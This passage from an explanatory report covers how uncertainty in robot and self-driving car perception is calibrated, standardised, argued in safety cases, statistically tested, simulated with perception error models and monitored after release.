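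Comparisons also have to account for how often each robot asks for help, since asking more often can raise its success rate. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) therefore measures success across a range of help rates.

None of these results shows that a robot calibrated in a laboratory would keep its success rate in a family's kitchen. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting calibration data in the home, with the owner stating what they meant by each instruction. Their experiments used 400 examples. A family giving ten instructions a day would need 40 days to provide that many, and would have to start again if its habits changed much.

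### What home devices tell each other

Matter, an industry standard that lets home devices from different makers work together, has fields for some kinds of uncertainty. In version 1.4, from 2024, a temperature sensor can report a tolerance, and an air-quality sensor can report an uncertainty for a gas concentration. Both fields are optional, but electricity meters must state their accuracy.

The temperature field is hard to use in a calculation because it doesn't include a probability. If a sensor reports a tolerance of ±1°C and all errors within that range are equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.58°C. If the tolerance is three standard deviations, the standard deviation is 0.33°C. A controller that weights sensors by the inverse of their variance would give the sensor three times as much weight in the second case.

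Smoke alarms and occupancy sensors have no confidence field in that version. A smoke alarm reports its smoke state as normal, warning or critical. It can also report that its battery is weak, its hardware is faulty or someone has muted it. A controller can use these reports to determine when not to rely on the absence of an alarm. An occupancy sensor reports only whether it detects someone.

A controller therefore has to get the missing probability from elsewhere. Suppose someone is at home half the time, and a motion sensor misses them in 30% of the hours they are there. If it never reports an empty home as occupied, the chance that someone is there after an hour without movement is

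0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

A figure of 30% may be low enough to turn down the heating, but it is far too high to cancel a fall alarm. It also depends on the home, because a sensor that works well in a busy kitchen may miss someone reading in an armchair.

There is very little evidence on how controllers use these fields. No known published test shows how many devices fill in the optional fields, or whether any widely used controller changes its decisions because of them.

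## Building the safety case against the standards

A smoke alarm is certified by passing a fixed set of tests. No fixed set could cover everything a self-driving car will encounter, so standards bodies and regulators increasingly want manufacturers to provide a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several documents describe what a safety case should contain, but they cover different hazards, most are voluntary, and none limits how often a car may fail to detect a pedestrian.

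### Four voluntary standards

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could arise, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The more serious hazards get a level from A to D, and each level requires stricter development and testing than the one before. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours.

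ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused by limited performance or foreseeable misuse rather than by a fault. For example, a camera may work as designed but be unable to see through fog. Uber's software in Tempe was limited in this way too, since its design made no allowance for jaywalking. Engineers identify the conditions that can lead to such harm, reduce the risk from them, and keep searching for unknown ones. They also have to set their own limit for the remaining risk and justify it.

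ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI in road vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, the design and testing of the model, and checks during operation. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. Koopman, who criticised Cruise's design, led its writing. The standard lists many topics that the argument has to address and calls for an independent assessment.

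| Standard | What it covers | Question about a pedestrian missed in rain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | Did a camera or computer fail? | Whether a working camera sees well enough |
| ISO 21448 | Limited performance and misuse | Did the engineers know that rain hides people, and reduce the risk? | The acceptable miss rate |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Did the training and test data include enough rain? | The uncertainty method and the calibration error allowed |
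| UL 4600 | The whole safety case | Does the argument deal with rain, and has an independent assessor checked it? | The performance needed to pass |

These standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer does not break the law merely by departing from one. However, a carmaker can contractually require a supplier to follow a standard, and a court may treat the standard as evidence of good practice.

### A standard for uncertainty itself

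DIN SPEC 92005 is about uncertainty in machine learning. The catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards institute, *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), lists it as a free 46-page document. A consortium wrote it under a procedure that doesn't require the broad public consensus needed for a full DIN standard.

The document's requirements and recommendations fill only about three pages, under twelve headings. The table lists five of those headings, with evidence that a team building a pedestrian detector might offer for each. The evidence is illustrative and isn't quoted from the document.

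| Heading | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Sources | A list of what could make the detector wrong, including sensor noise, bad labels and use outside the tested conditions |
| Statistical confidence | An upper limit for each error rate as well as the measured rate |
| Calibration | Reliability diagrams from separate test images, by weather and distance |
| Overconfidence | The error rate among the detector's most confident outputs |
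| System integration | Tests that the planner reads the estimate correctly and has a safe response when it is missing |

Calibration and overconfidence have separate headings, which makes sense because the usual calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A detector that is five points too cautious gets the same score as one that is five points too confident. Kulaga explains the difference in *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, on behalf of IABG, the German company that initiated the document. If a car park's number-plate reader is underconfident, drivers have to take a paper ticket they didn't need. If a self-driving car is overconfident about a road sign, it may act on a misreading.

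The document ends with two examples, a drone that lands by camera and a network that recognizes traffic signs. The traffic-sign example uses the uncertainty wrapper described earlier, which suits several of the headings. The wrapper's upper limits on error rates address statistical confidence, people can read its decision tree, and it works with any network.

DIN SPEC 92005 is less useful for deciding whether a detector is good enough. According to AI Standards Hub's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), its scope excludes the uncertainty criteria needed for assistance systems and for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area. A carmaker can therefore use the document to organise its uncertainty estimates, but not to justify a 2% miss rate for pedestrians.

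An international version is in preparation as ISO/IEC TS 25223. DIN's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (2024) gives the start date as 6 August 2024 and assigns the work to a joint group on functional safety and AI. The proposal, put online by the British standards body BSI, follows the German document almost chapter by chapter. Progress has been slow, and in May 2026 a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (2024) still showed stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. ISO's listing, *Recommandations et exigences pour la quantification de l'incertitude dans les systèmes d'IA*, adds that a working group has prepared a draft.

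### Which rules are binding

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations consist of two texts because countries belong to different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. It is much broader than Regulation 157, which covers only automated lane keeping.

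The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a treaty that includes the United States, though it does not directly bind manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

Both texts depend on the safety case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. They must also show that their simulations and track tests are credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) reports that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on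 strict pass/fail tests.

This gives a manufacturer a place to present its uncertainty estimates, but no target figure. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have each manufacturer explain how it applies that comparison, and would accept more than one approach. Two companies could then offer different miss rates and both argue that they comply. Britain has also pointed out that the regulation has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to a September paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

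The United States is heading towards standard tests for self-driving cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to define and measure the "behavioral competencies" these cars need, with final rules before the end of President Trump's term. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply. Clear tests are easier to enforce than a safety argument, but passing a test with one pedestrian and one rain setting doesn't establish a reliable miss rate in rain.

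For now, crash reporting is the binding federal duty closest to this subject. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes an order that requires companies to report certain crashes within a set time. The agency is also rewriting its 2017 voluntary guidance. One of the proposed chapters covers the safety case, and comments are open until 31 July 2027.

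Two bills in Congress would require a safety case. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, manufacturers would have to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The bill passed a committee-stage vote 12 to 11 in February (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026).

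The BUILD America 250 Act had much broader support, passing a House committee by 62 to 2 in May. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that the act would give the government two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then have to show that an automated lorry or bus is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that the act would not cover most robotaxis. By mid-June 2026, neither bill had passed the full House.

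### An argument about pedestrians in rain

A safety case contains many small claims, each with its own evidence. Engineers can work backwards from the harm to find out which claims matter. In *Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties*, Zhang (2024) did this for an automated shuttle bus, first analysing its hazards and then measuring errors in pedestrians' positions, an uncertainty the analysis had identified.

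A manufacturer that claims its detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians in rain must define its terms before anyone can test the claim. A better version is "In daylight and rain, this version of the detector finds at least 98% of visible pedestrians before they are within 40 metres." A car at 50 km/h needs about 38 metres to stop if it reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s², so it may have to brake harder if the detector finds a pedestrian closer than that.

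The table sets out the argument, with invented test results.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test resembles real use | Rain, light, clothing and lens condition match the fleet's records | Lorries throw up spray on the road but not on the test track |
| The test counts every pedestrian | Test walkers carry position trackers | Annotators using camera images overlook the people the detector misses |
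| The miss rate is low enough | 12 misses in 1,200 encounters, with an upper limit of 1.6% at 95% confidence | The encounters are not independent |
| The test used the software in the car | Tests of the compressed network on the vehicle's computer | A later update changes the network |
| The car can tell when the claim applies | Tests of the rain and light sensors | The car takes dusk for daylight |

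Assurance engineers call the entries in the last column *defeaters*. Any of them can invalidate the claim without changing the 12 or the 1,200. For example, the encounters might come from 40 drives with 30 pedestrians each. Pedestrians on the same drive share the rain, the street and the dirty lens. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 encounters carry about as much information as 308 independent ones (1,200 / (1 + 29 × 0.1)). The measured rate is still 1%, but the upper limit rises to about 2.5%, so the claim fails.

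Missing labels cause a similar problem. If annotators had labeled the pedestrians from camera images and overlooked ten people whom the detector also missed, the true count would be 22 misses in 1,210, and the upper limit would be 2.6%.

An average can hide the worst conditions here too. Suppose 150 of the encounters took place in heavy rain, with 5 misses, and the other 1,050 in lighter rain, with 7. The upper limit on the miss rate is about 1.25% for lighter rain but 6.9% for heavy rain. The manufacturer could restrict the claim to lighter rain and have the car slow down or stop in heavy rain. The manufacturer should then confirm the restricted claim with new data, because it chose the restriction after seeing which results were bad. The safety case must also show that the car can measure how hard it is raining.

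### How much driving can prove

For claims about very rare events, the amount of evidence is the main obstacle. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show a miss rate below 2% in heavy rain, the manufacturer would need about 150 encounters in a row without a miss. That is feasible. Kalra and Paddock applied the same rule to deaths in 2016, in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, it would have to drive

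3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were really 20% safer than people, it would take about 5 billion miles to have even an even chance of proving that they were safer at all.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so a large fleet can now cover these distances. But that total spans many versions of the software, and strictly speaking the count restarts with each version. An engineer can argue that most updates change little, but the safety case then depends on that argument as well as on the miles.

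Less severe events give results sooner. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. However, a car that causes fewer minor injuries doesn't necessarily cause fewer deaths.

Another way to establish a small probability is to multiply larger ones. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. Testing the pair directly would take 30,000 encounters without a joint miss, but about 300 flawless encounters could establish each sensor's 1% rate. This shortcut works only if the misses are independent. Suppose each sensor misses 15% of pedestrians in heavy rain, which accounts for 5% of encounters, and 0.26% the rest of the time. Each still misses 1% overall, but both miss the same person about once in 900 encounters, eleven times the rate calculated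 by multiplying.

### Testing the planner with realistic mistakes

A 2% miss rate does not mean that the car hits 2% of pedestrians. Most misses are brief, and the car usually has time to recover. To find out how many lead to a collision, engineers can run the planner in simulation with a *perception error model*. This replaces the sensors and the perception network with a statistical model of their mistakes:

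perceived scene = true scene + error

The simulator has the true scene. The model adds errors to it, such as a missing, misplaced or misclassified pedestrian, about as often as the real system would make them, and the planner responds to the altered scene. This needs far less computation than generating artificial camera images and running the network on them.

The errors have to be realistic in their timing as well as their frequency. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in five particular frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In practice, whatever hid her in one frame is probably still there in the next. If the chance of another miss after a miss is 80%, the chance of missing all five is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%. The average miss rate is still 10%, but a half-second gap at ten frames a second is about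 4,000 times as likely. A planner that looked safe with independent errors might brake too late with correlated ones.

Piazzoni and colleagues proposed a formal definition of perception error models in 2020. They list position, the object's properties, occlusion and time as factors that affect the errors. In 2023 they built a model from nuScenes data and the open-source driving software Apollo. It divides the area around the car into zones and levels of occlusion, and uses a hidden Markov model, in which each error depends on an unseen state that carries over from one moment to the next.

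Estimating the rate of rare collisions still takes many simulated drives, but engineers can reduce the number by making dangerous errors more common in simulation and correcting for it afterwards. If a long gap in detection occurs in one drive in 10,000, they can simulate it in one in ten and count each resulting collision as a thousandth of a collision. Innes and Ramamoorthy used a version of this technique, called importance sampling, to test emergency braking in 2023.

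The model can also help find weaknesses in the planner. Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) systematically constructed perception errors that score well on the usual accuracy measures but still make a planner fail. A good accuracy score, even if correct, is therefore not enough evidence for a safety case.

A perception error model can only reproduce the kinds of mistakes in its data, so one built from dry-day data will underestimate errors in rain. Zhang's real-world tests included snow and compared ways of updating the error model for it. Engineers should also check the model by running the real perception system and the simulated one on the same recorded drives, then comparing both the error rates and the planner's decisions.

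### What to monitor after release

The evidence in a safety case describes the past, so the manufacturer has to keep checking it. The UN texts require companies to report critical and significant occurrences, and cars to record safety-relevant data. Crashes are too rare to show quickly that a detector is getting worse, so regulators are also looking at earlier signs, which they call leading *safety performance indicators*.

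The European Commission tested distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision as crash indicators, using recorded human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both are useful signals, but because crashes are so rare, most alarms based on them would still be false.

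The miss rate is the direct indicator for the rain claim. The car can't report a miss when it happens, but it often detects the pedestrian later. If it first detects her at 15 metres, engineers can trace her path backwards and check whether she was visible at 40. They also need people to check a random sample of recordings for pedestrians that every sensor missed.

Coverage is easier to monitor, because the car soon observes where each pedestrian went. If a 90% range is correct, 1,000 independent forecasts should contain about 100 misses, with a standard deviation of 9.5. An alarm set at 130 misses would go off falsely in about one check in 750. A team that checks ten kinds of weather and road every week makes 520 checks a year, so it has about an even chance of at least one false alarm in that time. If the true coverage fell to 85%, each check would detect the fall 96% of the time. With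 only 100 forecasts and an alarm set at 20 misses, that drops to 11%, so rare conditions need longer monitoring periods.

Some changes should prompt a new calibration check before any alarm sounds:

- a new camera, lens position or windscreen
- a retrained or compressed network
- a new city or season
- a change to the planner that alters how people react to the car

If the errors have the same pattern but the stated ranges are too narrow, recalibration is enough. If the detector now misses 4% of pedestrians in rain, the manufacturer must improve it. Until then, the manufacturer must reduce the car's speed in rain or remove rain from the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system may drive. Claims Journal reports that Waymo did something similar in 2026, when it recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction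 zones at speed.

A fault that affects every car at once needs a plan made in advance. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A British paper suggests considering requirements for how a car behaves when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Both would have applied to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut.
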